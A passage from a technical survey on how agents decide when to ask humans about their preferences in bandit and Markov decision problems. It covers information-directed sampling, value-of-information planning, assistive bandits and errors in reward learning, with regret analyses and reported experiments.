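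This criticism is weaker against Jeon and Van Roy's rule, which uses a ratio instead of a fixed bonus. IDS never chooses an action with more than twice the expected regret of the best-looking action. Displaying everything has an expected regret of zero, so the shop would never experiment. Similarly, in the alignment problem, irrelevant questions waste part of the exploration, but they can't prolong it once the agent is sure of the best arm.

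The original rule has its own problem at the first step. A first outcome or a first answer alone does not change the probability of any possible mean reward for the arm, so the arm's probability of being the best remains 1/16. All 32 actions therefore have zero information gain, and the original ratio divides by zero.

Russo and Van Roy say that when every action has zero information gain, the agent already knows the best action. That holds in their setting, where the agent can compute the reward from the outcome, but not when the reward is hidden. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which sampling one arm twice reveals the best arm, although the first sample alone has zero information gain.

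*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) has the agent take the action with the lowest expected regret when every action's information gain is zero. This convention is enough to get started in the alignment problem, where the agent would pull some arm. After that, either asking about the same arm or pulling it again gives information about which arm is best, so the information ratio is well defined.

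Counting all information avoids the problem, because every action then has a positive gain. It also makes the calculation easy, since the gain from an action depends on a single beta distribution. But it gives the agent more to learn. The agent can acquire at most ln 16, or 2.8 nats, of information about which of 16 arms is best, compared with up to 166 nats about φ and θ in a million steps. If the original rule had the same bound on its ratio, its regret bound would be much smaller, but nobody seems to have established such a bound for this problem. A compromise would be to start with Jeon and Van Roy's measure and switch to the original once the agent has a few answers.

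### The experiment

Jeon and Van Roy tested IDS on the beta-Bernoulli problem with 16 arms. They drew ten problems from the flat prior and plotted average cumulative regret for IDS and for two explore-then-exploit agents, one that explores for 3,200 steps and one that explores for 16,000. On the plot's logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 means linear regret and a slope of 1/2 means regret that grows as √t. Both baselines have slope 1 while they explore. Their curves then flatten, but later steepen towards slope 1 again because in some of the ten problems the agent has settled on the wrong arm. The IDS curve has a slope close to 1/2 at large t, similar to the plotted reference line 16√t.

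This is good evidence that IDS works in the problem it was applied to. The agent asks enough to keep improving, its regret is sublinear, and nobody had to choose the length of an exploration phase. The evidence that IDS is better than simpler rules is weaker, because neither baseline adjusts its exploration to the horizon. The comparison leaves out an explore-then-exploit agent that does, whose regret would be about 9√T by the earlier estimate, and an agent that asks at random at a falling rate.

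The slope of a regret curve shows how fast regret grows, not how large it is. At a million steps, the reference line 16√t equals 16,000, while the shorter baseline's estimated regret was about 9,400. If the regret of IDS were close to the reference line, the shorter baseline would still have lower regret at that point, and IDS would do better only later.

The slope is also uncertain evidence about the long run. By the calculation above, IDS has linear regret for about the first 400 steps, so its curve must start with a slope of 1 and bend downwards. A slope near 1/2 towards the end may be the final rate, or it may still be falling. The growth rate depends most on problems in which the best two arms are nearly tied, and a sample of ten problems may contain none with a small enough gap.

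All of the tests use the same number of arms, the same query cost and a prior that exactly matches how the problems were generated. None of them includes arms that share outcomes, as in the conference example, or a human whose answers follow a different rule from the one the agent assumes. An agent that is wrongly certain would calculate a low expected regret, and IDS would make it stop asking.

Results from other problems suggest that the rule performs well beyond this one. In an ordinary bandit with ten yes/no arms and 1,000 steps, Russo and Van Roy measured an average regret of 18.0 for their original version and 28.1 for Thompson sampling. They had not expected this advantage, because Thompson sampling is known to be very effective there. IDS required far more computation, taking about 0.011 seconds per decision compared with 0.000025 seconds for Thompson sampling. With 70 arms, IDS took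 0.19 seconds.

IDS may explore too little when only a few steps remain. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) compares several rules for choosing one action in a short sequence. At that step, IDS had an average regret of 0.65, against 1.19 for a rule that only maximised information gain and 1.09 for one that looked a step ahead. By the final step the order was reversed. IDS had learned less from its lower-regret action, and its regret was now 0.049, against 0.029 and 0.031 for the other two rules.

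Hirling and colleagues add a parameter to the ratio to make the agent greedier or more exploratory, which could help adjust for this. When a problem is too complex to calculate either part of the ratio, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) suggests asking language models to score each action's regret and information gain. The guarantees above would not apply to such scores, because the proofs assume the agent computes both quantities correctly from its beliefs.

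### Whether IDS can reach √T

Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true regret of IDS is of order √(|A|T), as in the ordinary bandit, and that only their proof technique prevents them from proving it. Whether this is plausible depends on what the regret is averaged over.

A rate better than T^(2/3) appears to be impossible in the worst case, because by the lower bound derived earlier, every agent has regret of order T^(2/3) on some version of the alignment problem. The proof of that bound picks the good arm at random, so it also describes a prior, a different one for each horizon, under which even average regret is of order T^(2/3). Any proof of the conjecture therefore has to use some special feature of the flat prior. The cubed-ratio argument uses such a feature only to limit the total information, so T^(2/3) is the best rate it could have given.

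*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) analyses a version of IDS that needs no prior and replaces expected regret with estimates of how far each action falls short of the best one. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) shows that this one algorithm achieves nearly the best possible worst-case regret rate in every linear partial monitoring game with finitely many actions. That rate is T^(2/3) in games where the player must take a clearly worse action to learn. The paper also notes that neither optimism nor Thompson sampling achieves sublinear regret in all of these games.

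The theorem covers the alignment problem only if the agent already knows φ. It assumes that the mean reward and the mean observation are both linear in the unknown quantities. An arm's mean reward is linear in θ when φ is known, but when both are unknown it contains their product, which no single observation measures. The theorem therefore supports using IDS to learn preferences when that means giving up some reward, but a worst-case guarantee for learning the environment at the same time would need a new proof.

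An average loss of order √T over the flat prior looks achievable, and the true rate may be lower. The argument is heuristic and ignores constants and logarithms. Suppose the best two arms differ by a gap of size d, and the agent has asked n questions about each. While n is below 1/d², the agent can't tell them apart, and the better-looking one has an expected regret of about 1/√n. IDS makes the agent ask with a probability about equal to that regret, so the number of questions and the loss both grow like t^(2/3). Once n reaches about 1/d², the agent has lost about 1/d², its uncertainty falls quickly, and it almost stops asking. Its total loss is therefore about 1/d² or T^(2/3), whichever is smaller.

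Under the flat prior, the gap d is below T^(−1/3) with probability about T^(−1/3). These near ties lose T^(2/3) each, so they add about T^(1/3) to the average. Adding up 1/d² over the larger gaps also gives about T^(1/3). An explore-then-exploit agent with a phase of fixed length can't match this average, because it asks as many questions when one arm is far ahead as when two are nearly tied. If the heuristic is right, averaged regret grows more slowly than the conjecture requires, and the slope of 1/2 in the experiment would fall in a longer run.

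## Planning several questions ahead

An agent using information-directed sampling ignores how many steps remain, so it may learn things it has no time left to use. An agent can instead estimate how much reward an answer will bring and compare this with what it gives up by asking. This is difficult because the benefit of one answer often depends on the answers that follow it.

### Why one question is too few

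The value of information is the reward an agent expects if it makes an observation before choosing, minus the reward it expects if it chooses now. If μ_a is the mean reward of arm a, X is the observation and n steps remain afterwards, the value of X is

n × ( E[max_a E(μ_a | X)] − max_a E(μ_a) ).

This is zero unless some possible result would change which arm looks best. A single result often can't change that, even when a series of results could.

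In a bandit with paid feedback, the agent pays a fee of 1 to see the reward of a pull. In this example, the agent knows that arm A earns 0.6 on average. It has seen four successes and four failures from arm B, so its belief about B is Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.5. One more success would raise that mean to 0.545 and two would raise it to 0.583, both still below 0.6, while three would raise it to 0.615. One or two observations therefore have no value on their own, however long the horizon is. The table shows the results of buying a fixed number of observations with 2,000 steps remaining afterwards. The agent loses 1.1 on average per observation, which is the fee plus the 0.1 less it expects to earn from B than from A.

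| Observations of B | Probability that B then looks better | Average gain per later step | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0042 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.0095 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.0145 | 7.0 |

An agent that looks only one observation ahead commits to A immediately and misses an average gain of 8. Krueger and colleagues give this as the reason greedy estimates of the value of information make an agent stop asking too early. In the beta-Bernoulli alignment problem, the difficulty arises at the first step, because an outcome and an answer are each worthless without the other.

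An agent could do better than any row of the table by deciding after each result whether to ask another question. But to plan this exactly, it has to consider every belief state it might reach. By the earlier estimate for paid feedback, there are about 100⁴, or 100 million, of these states with two arms and 100 steps. In the alignment problem, the agent counts both outcomes and answers for each arm, which doubles the exponent and gives about 10¹⁶ states.

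### Why arms can't have separate scores

For the ordinary bandit with discounted rewards, the Gittins index avoids this explosion by giving each arm a score that doesn't depend on the other arms. Krueger and colleagues state that no such score can work when the agent pays for feedback, because the choice between two arms can depend on a third. They cite an example by Nicholas Hay and colleagues, and the example below shows the same thing.

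Suppose 100 steps remain, and looking at an arm once reveals its mean reward exactly but subtracts 2 from the agent's total reward. Arm A's mean is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. Arm B's mean is 0.95 with probability 0.1 and 0.45 otherwise. Both means have an expected value of 0.5. The agent already knows arm C's mean.

If C earns 0, the agent should look at A first. Assuming it makes the best use of any second look, this leaves it 8.25 better off on average than choosing without looking, compared with 7.45 if it looks at B first. If C earns 0.7, A can't beat it, so looking at A is worthless, but looking at B still raises the expected total by 2.5, which is more than the fee. A score computed separately for each option would have to reverse its ranking of A and B between the two cases, even though only C's earnings have changed.

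### The cost of changing one's mind

Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic, which Tucker and colleagues later compared with their own stopping rules, avoids planning over all these beliefs. It estimates how many observations would be needed to reverse the agent's present ranking, and compares their cost with the regret from committing now. The number of observations is

m = max{1, ⌈2 · min_i ((T_i + 1) · Δ_i)²⌉},

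where T_i is the number of times the agent has observed arm i, Δ_i is the gap between its estimated mean and the leader's, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The minimum covers all arms except the leader. To close a gap of Δ_i, an arm needs roughly (T_i + 1)·Δ_i more successes than expected, and a chance surplus of that size typically takes a number of trials proportional to its square.

The agent pays for feedback if

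c · m < α × (expected regret from committing to the leader now),

where c is the fee and α is a constant that the designer chooses. While this holds, an ordinary bandit algorithm picks the arms. When it fails, the agent commits to the leader for the rest of the run.

In the example with A at 0.6 and eight observations of B, the gap is 0.1. This gives (9 × 0.1)² = 0.81, and doubling and rounding up gives m = 2. The agent expects committing to A to lose an average of 0.0235 per step, or 47 over 2,000 steps, because B might be the better arm. With α = 1 and a fee of 2, the agent compares 4 with 47, so it pays the fee. With a fee of 50, it compares 100 with 47, so it commits to A.

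Both decisions are right. At a fee of 50, even certainty about B would be worth less than the fee for one observation. At a fee of 2, the agent could buy up to four observations and stop at the first failure. Fees under this plan average about 4, and the plan gains 8.4.

But the rule can make the agent keep paying for too long. With the same beliefs and a fee of 2, it would still pay with 171 steps left, when that plan would gain only 0.7. The rule assumes that m observations would remove all the regret from committing, but here two observations can't reverse the ranking. A smaller α makes the agent stop sooner.

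Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 steps with fees of 2 and 50. They compared it with a method that estimates the value of several observations at once by approximating beliefs as normal distributions, with asking at random with probability 1/t, and with a bandit algorithm that stops paying once it favours a single arm. The heuristic never quite beat the best of these, but it was more reliable across the two fees. On a bandit with six arms, one with a mean of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than a stopping time fixed in advance and was much less sensitive to the setting chosen. The gaps between the top means are fairly wide, so this test doesn't show how the heuristic handles near ties.

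This rule would need adapting for the alignment problem. If the agent knows φ for an arm, a gap of Δ in expected reward corresponds to a gap of Δ/|2φ − 1| in θ. The number of answers needed to close the gap therefore grows by a factor of 1/(2φ − 1)², which is 1.6 for φ = 0.9 and 100 for φ = 0.55. An adapted rule would thus avoid questions about arms whose outcomes are close to random. An agent that doesn't know φ would also have to estimate how many pulls it needs, and nobody seems to have worked out such a version.

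### Searching a tree of future beliefs

Schulze and Evans estimate the value of questions by simulation. They treat what the agent believes as part of its situation, so that seeing a reward moves the agent from one situation to another. Their algorithm then searches a tree of possible futures. In each simulation, it

1. draws a possible world from the agent's current beliefs;
2. moves down the tree, favouring actions that have earned a lot in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried;
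3. plays out the remaining steps with a simple default policy once it reaches the edge of the tree;
4. adds the total reward, minus any fees, to the record of every action it took in the tree.

After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The search uses a form of optimism in step 2, but only to choose which futures to simulate. This optimism doesn't stop the agent from asking questions, because the simulations include the later benefits of a question.

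BAMCP, an earlier algorithm of this kind, almost never asked questions. Its default policy ignored what the agent had learned within the simulation. Even if one arm gave a reward on all ten simulated pulls, the policy was just as likely to pick the other arm next. Asking a question in simulation therefore seemed to reduce the total reward without any benefit, so the agent didn't ask, and the default policy never received the real rewards it needed to improve.

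Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, uses a default policy that learns during each simulation. It also runs several simulations from the edge of the tree before extending it, so one unlucky run is less likely to rule out a question.

They tested both algorithms on a bandit with two arms that paid with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The fee was 0.5, and the algorithms ran 200,000 simulations per decision. With more than 15 steps, BAMCP++ mostly earned about as much as an agent that always pulled the better arm and paid the fee three times. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random.

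Even BAMCP++ did poorly at shorter horizons. With 15 steps, it still rated not asking above asking at the first step after 100,000 simulations. A calculation that looks only one question ahead, though, shows that asking is better. The agent's prior was Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each arm, so a success raises the estimate for an arm to 0.75 and a failure lowers it to 0.25. After a failure, the agent can switch to the other arm, which is still at 0.5. Asking therefore gains an average of 0.125 per later step, or 1.75 over the remaining 14, for a fee of 0.5. By the same calculation, waiting one step to ask loses only 0.125. Noise in the simulations can easily hide such a small difference, and if the agent decides to wait at every step, it never asks.

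Schulze and Evans also tried tasks in which actions move the agent between states. In "Late Fork", the agent has a choice only at the last state, while in "Early Fork" it chooses a route at the start. They compared tree search with the mind-changing cost heuristic and with a rule under which the agent queries the reward the first N times it takes each action in each state.

| Task | Episodes | Tree search | First N visits | Mind-changing cost |
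|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks, 5 states each | not comparable | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 30 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 50 | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The maximum total reward in a fork task equals the number of episodes. Tree search did best on the random tasks and on the fork tasks with 30 episodes, though its lead in the larger Early Fork was very small. At 50 episodes, the simple rule did best on every fork task. The largest of these involves 250 decisions, so tree search has far more possible futures to cover but still only 200,000 simulations for each decision.

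The simple rule did well partly because Schulze and Evans chose N on random tasks whose rewards varied about as much as those in the fork tasks. If some rewards were much noisier than others, a single N would work badly. The mind-changing cost heuristic did poorly even though they tuned it separately for each task. Without that tuning, the agent asked far too often. Their version of the heuristic uses an upper limit on how much better the best policy could be, which probably overstates what the agent would gain by asking.

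### Planning whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues call their planner for the hidden-utility bandit "active teacher selection". It keeps a probability for each possible combination of item utilities and arm distributions, and uses tree search to choose between pulling an arm and querying a particular teacher. To save computation, the search considers only a sample of these combinations.

Here too, the default policy matters. Freedman and colleagues compared one that picks any action at random, one that picks only among the arms at random, and one that, at the edge of the tree, calculates which arm looks best and keeps pulling it. The last worked best because the estimated value of a question then includes how much it improves the agent's later choice, which BAMCP's default policy failed to capture.

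The planner earned the most reward in the conference problem, though this seems to be largely because it chose the right professor. The planner and the explore-then-exploit agents all recommended the best of the three conferences about twice as often as an agent that picked at random. Random picks are right a third of the time, so the planner and the explore-then-exploit agents still missed the best conference on roughly a third of steps. The planner was also still asking questions and trying other conferences late in the run.

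In another test, Freedman and colleagues added fees for asking the three professors, in the ratio 1:2:3, and scaled them up together. As the fees rose, the planner asked less often and took longer to find the best conference, but its total reward fell only slightly. This is desirable behavior in a planner, and an agent with a fixed exploration phase cannot adjust to the fees in the same way.

The options in the vaccine trial are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine. The items are the symptoms a patient shows afterwards, with utilities of 8 for no symptoms, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever.

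| Option | No symptoms | Cough | Fever | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Vaccine B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.75 |
| No vaccine | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

The "teachers" are a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a laboratory PCR test ($62). These fees convert to 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31 in utility. The teachers correctly rank a cough above a fever 71%, 96% and 99.8% of the time, respectively, at the β values that Freedman and colleagues assign them.

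The planner earned slightly less than an agent that picked options at random without testing, mainly because each test uses a step that could have been spent treating a patient. Random treatment earns 6.08 per step, so a PCR test reduces the total reward by about 6.4, of which the fee is only 5%. Knowing the best option adds 1.42 per step. If the discount factor was 0.99, as in the conference experiments, perfect knowledge from the start would be worth 142, enough to offset about 22 PCR tests.

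A better prior would have made these tests unnecessary. Vaccine A gives patients the highest chance of no symptoms and the lowest chance of a fever, so it is best for anyone who prefers no symptoms to a cough and a cough to a fever. An agent that knew this order of preference could identify vaccine A from the patients' symptoms alone. The designers of a real trial would have given the planner this order, but here it had to use steps to learn it.

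### Do planners scale?

Jeon and Van Roy object that planners become unmanageable in large problems. They prefer simpler exploration rules that can use approximate measures of a neural network's uncertainty. The experiments above support their criticism of tree search. Schulze and Evans needed 200,000 simulations per decision for two arms, and the advantage of their search disappeared in longer tasks. Freedman and colleagues tested three items, three arms and three teachers, and acknowledge that their method of tracking beliefs limits their approach to small problems. An agent that used this method to track the 32 unknown numbers in the 16-arm alignment problem, with ten possible values for each, would have to consider 10³² combinations.

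However, an agent using Thompson sampling or optimism, two of the three scalable rules that Jeon and Van Roy name, never asks a question in their own problem. They tested the third, information-directed sampling, on only 16 arms and without a neural network. There seems to be no direct comparison between it and a planner on the same alignment problem. In principle, the planner has a clear advantage in short runs because it accounts for the remaining steps.

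An agent can also plan without searching a full tree. Krueger and colleagues propose simulating a few simple strategies, such as querying each action the first 5, 10 or 20 times, in worlds drawn from the agent's beliefs. The agent adopts the strategy that earns the most on average and can repeat the comparison as it learns. In the alignment problem, it could choose the length of an exploration phase this way instead of using the rough formula n ≈ 0.13·√T derived earlier for 16 arms. The number of simulations depends on how many strategies the agent compares, not on the number of possible futures. The agent may miss a better strategy that it didn't simulate, but it can still account for the combined benefit of many questions.

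### When actions have later consequences

In a bandit, the agent faces the same arms at every step. In many other tasks, an action also determines where the agent can go next, so whether a reward is worth asking about depends on the available routes. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, the agent passes through a corridor whichever way it turns at the fork at the end, so knowing the corridor's reward would not help it choose a route.

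This idea leads to a rule for how often to query an action in a given state. For each state-action pair, the agent estimates how much better it could plan if it knew the reward. The number of queries is this estimate times the number of episodes left, divided by the query cost and scaled by a constant that controls how readily the agent queries. For the corridor's rewards, the rule gives zero queries.

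Krueger and colleagues tested such rules over 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. As expected, these rules did better in the corridor than rules that ignored the layout. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, rules that chose the number of queries by simulation did better, because the other rules made too many queries. When the query cost was high, an agent that made no queries also did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests were not a rigorous evaluation.

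An agent using tree search can learn which states matter without a separate rule for identifying them. In a three-state Late Fork with 20 episodes, Schulze and Evans's agent never asked at the unavoidable actions but had a positive probability of asking at the fork. This was true even when the agent didn't know at the start where its actions led, as long as it knew which actions were available in each state.

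Sometimes the agent also has to act before it can ask, for instance by going to a room where a supervisor can see it. Monitored Markov decision processes model this with a "monitor", which has its own states and determines whether the agent sees a reward. *Beyond Optimism* handles this with an exploration rule based on the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least. The agent sets out to try that combination again whenever log t / n exceeds a threshold, where t is the current step and n is the number of times it has tried the combination. With a threshold of 1, it aims to try every combination about 9 times in 10,000 steps and 14 times in a million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

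In tests with five kinds of monitor and 100 runs each, this was the only one of six methods that found the best policy in most runs of every task. But the tests scored only the policies the agents learned, not the penalties they incurred for seeing rewards while learning. The rule also makes an agent explore parts of the world that can't affect any decision. In the corridor, an agent following it would make sure to observe rewards that Krueger and colleagues' agent could ignore.

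Some rewards may remain hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent choosing between three doors. One leads to gold, another to a snake, and the third to either treasure or a snake, but the agent can never see which. Their algorithm uses some episodes to look for rewards it has not yet seen, and in the others it assumes an unseen reward is as bad as possible. The agent therefore chooses the gold, even if the third door leads to treasure.

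This algorithm did better than the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 test problems and about as well on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first bound on how long such an agent behaves poorly. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as large for a supervisor who responds 5% of the time as for one who always responds. The algorithm counts visits to every state, so it works only when there are few enough states to list. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) replaces the list of rewards with a learned function that can estimate rewards in states the agent has not visited.

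An agent could also learn where its actions lead before it asks about preferences. In reward-free exploration, it has to learn the environment well enough to plan for any reward revealed later. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much exploration this takes, and the bound matches what existing algorithms achieve. The paper also gives a new algorithm for the easier case in which the reward comes from a small set of possibilities. An agent that already knows something about the human's preferences can therefore avoid preparing for every possible preference.

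Dueling posterior sampling, which Ellen Novoseller and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the environment and the preferences together. In each round, the agent draws two guesses from its beliefs, each covering both the environment and the preferences. It plans the best policy for each guess and carries out both policies, and the human says which run was better. The agent learns where its actions lead from the runs and which parts of a run the human values from the comparison. Thompson sampling works here because the human compares every pair of runs, so the agent never has to decide whether to ask. If each comparison had a fee, the agent would also need a rule for when to stop asking.

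## When the human is also learning or can be influenced

In the bandit alignment problem, a human's answer about a dish is as informative when they have never tasted it as when they have eaten it a hundred times. Real people often have to try something to know whether they like it. They may also be wrong about what an option will do, and a question can change their mind.

### Helping someone who is still learning

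*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps a human who doesn't yet know what they like. In each round the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The human then sees the arm pulled and its reward. The robot never sees the reward, so its only evidence is the sequence of suggestions. The robot incurs no penalty for receiving suggestions, but its pulls determine what the human can learn.

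The task is easy if the human already knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests another, because the robot can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove a bound on total expected regret that does not grow with the length of the run. The bound is 1 if the human suggests the better of two arms 80% of the time and that arm is better by 0.2.

The same robot can harm a human who is still learning. Suppose the human knows that arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, but doesn't know that arm B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The human tries B once and gets 0. They then suggest A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, to keep testing it. If they pulled the arms themselves, they would soon discover that B is better. But the robot treats each suggestion of B as a slip, because A is now the most frequent suggestion, and pulls A instead. In nearly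 a fifth of runs, the pair never returns to B and loses 0.3 on every step. Averaged over all runs, the loss is about 0.05 per step, whereas a human without the robot would eventually lose only 0.015.

Chan and colleagues prove a version of this failure for a purely greedy human, who never retries an arm that looks worse. Such a human could also get stuck without the robot, so the proof shows only that the robot may fail to help.

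A robot that accounts for the human's learning can avoid the problem. It pulls every arm now and then, whatever the human suggests, and otherwise pulls the arm they have suggested most often. If these extra pulls become rarer but never stop, the human's average for each arm approaches the true mean and the pair's average regret tends to zero. This only requires the human to suggest the arm with the highest observed average more often than any other arm.

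### Why a worse player can be a better partner

A human who follows "win-stay-lose-shift" repeats the last arm if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't. With two arms that give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, this human spends a fifth of the time on the worse arm and loses 0.06 per step on average, forever. But the robot can work out from each suggestion whether the last pull gave a reward, so it has the same information as an agent in an ordinary bandit and can use any rule for that problem to keep regret to order log T. A more skilled human, who averages many rewards, may suggest the same arm after a success as after a failure, so the robot learns less.

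Chan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the information the robot needs. If it picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, the suggestions must contain at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which of N arms is best. For four arms and an error rate of 10%, this is 0.8 bits. For two arms the bound is never above zero, so it does not constrain the suggestions.

The experiments used a neural network trained to act as the robot for simulated humans, in a task with four yes/no arms and 50 steps. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the same human playing alone.

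| Human's strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for a human who knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy form of optimism | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right robot, regret for win-stay-lose-shift fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The Gittins index did slightly worse with a robot's help because of imperfect training, since a robot could always copy the human's suggestions. Across variants of these strategies, assisted regret was lower when the early suggestions contained more information about the best arm, with a correlation of −0.82.

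A robot can also have the wrong model of how the human learns. The robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift reduced the reward of the human in the first row by 0.60, while the robot trained for that human improved the results of all four imperfect learners.

In another version, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. The trained robot first tried the arms evenly so that the human could learn about them, then watched what the human chose, and then repeated the arm they seemed to prefer. This gives an agent that is penalized for asking questions another reason to act before asking, because a human who has not experienced an outcome can say little about it.

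All of these humans are simulated, and training the robot required a complete model of the human's strategy. The results are a good reason to account for human learning, but they don't provide a practical way to do it with real people.

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested 52 people in the reverse arrangement, where the agent made suggestions and the person chose. Over 30 pulls of six arms, people and an optimistic agent each had an average regret of 23 when playing alone, and a version of the agent that explored less as the end approached had 22. But people paired with the second agent had about 6 less regret than people paired with the first. Pandya and colleagues call this difference significant, though the test result they give compares the second agent with a much worse one that picked at random 90% of the time.

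People changed their choice to match a suggestion only about once in 30 pulls. The suggestions seem to have worked mainly by affecting which arms people chose later.

### What a learner's choices reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the rewards, and who can't intervene. After each step, the observer estimates what every action is worth to the learner.

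Suppose first that the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The observer can then predict that the learner's latest choice is the best action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret of anyone who followed these predictions would exceed the bound on the learner's regret by at most 1.

But the observer can't find out how much the learner values the other actions. A diner who always orders soup has no regret if soup is worth 1 and every other dish is worth 0, or if every dish is worth the same. The diner's choices are identical in the two cases, so any method of estimation has an error that grows in proportion to time in at least one case. An assistant that had watched this diner would have no basis for choosing another dish if the soup ran out.

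The observer can learn more if the learner's estimates approach the true rewards and the learner makes mistakes like the noisy teachers described earlier, because the observer can then infer the gaps between rewards from how often the learner chooses each action. If the learner's cumulative error grows like √T, so does the observer's, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so its constant can be large. With a rationality β of 5 and two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the learner picks the worse one 0.7% of the time, which multiplies the bound by about 150.

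These two assumptions about the learner conflict. With a fixed β, the learner keeps picking worse actions at a constant rate, so its own regret grows linearly. With β = 1 and the same two actions, it picks the worse one 27% of the time and loses an average of 0.27 per step.

For this noisy learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues list finding the best action as an open problem and conjecture a bound. Their existing result seems to give a weaker guarantee. If every estimated reward is within e of the true one, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the true best.

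### Answers that depend on beliefs

People who know what they like may still be wrong about which option provides it. Suppose a patient values alertness at 0.9 and drowsiness at 0.1. Drug 1 causes drowsiness 80% of the time and drug 2 causes it 20% of the time, but the patient believes the reverse. The true mean rewards are 0.26 for drug 1 and 0.74 for drug 2. The patient will say they prefer drug 1, and an agent that follows this advice loses an average of 0.48 in reward per step.

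An agent that has learned φ can make a more lasting mistake. It knows that drug 1 usually causes drowsiness. If it assumes the patient knows this too, it concludes that the patient likes being drowsy. It would then choose a third drug that always causes drowsiness and gives a reward of only 0.1.

The agent can avoid both mistakes by asking whether the patient would rather be drowsy or alert. The answer doesn't depend on what the patient believes about the drugs, and the agent can combine it with its own estimates of φ. Jeon and Van Roy's model assumes this separation.

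Asking about outcomes works only if people value those outcomes for their own sake. If the patient welcomes drowsiness as a sign that the drug is working, the patient's answer again depends on a belief. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

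Confusing means with ends can do great harm even when the human's beliefs are correct. Marklund and colleagues show this in a task with three states. In the waiting state the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. After leaving, the agent passes through a preparation state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a reward of M, and returns to waiting. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

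A human who looks ahead rates preparation highly because it leads to the goal. Suppose the agent therefore learns a reward of +1 for preparation instead of the true reward of −1. It then estimates that staying in preparation forever would earn 1 per step, while completing the cycle would earn 21/102 ≈ 0.21. So it stays in preparation and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards can produce this confusion. The method assumes that people judge a sequence of events only by the rewards within it. If people also consider what comes next when they compare single moves from the same state, the method recovers the long-run value of each state instead of its reward, even with unlimited data.

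*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that separates a person's rewards from their beliefs about what comes next. In this model, a person's score for a short sequence is the sum of the rewards r within it plus V, their estimate of the reward that will follow from its final state. The agent fits both r and V to the person's choices, but uses only r as its goal.

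In their example, a human wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The human therefore prefers a move away from the treasure. An agent that assumes the human understands the grid would infer a large reward at the left edge. In the new model, the mistaken belief affects V and leaves r correct.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that r represents the human's goals, even if the human's beliefs are wrong, under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the human's preferences between endless futures. Second, the human must judge all short sequences using one consistent belief about how the world continues, and under that belief the long-run average reward must not depend on the starting point.

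In the formula, V is the same for two sequences that end in the same state, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An assistant could therefore ask Alice to choose between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream, and her answer would depend only on taste.

### When the agent can steer the answer

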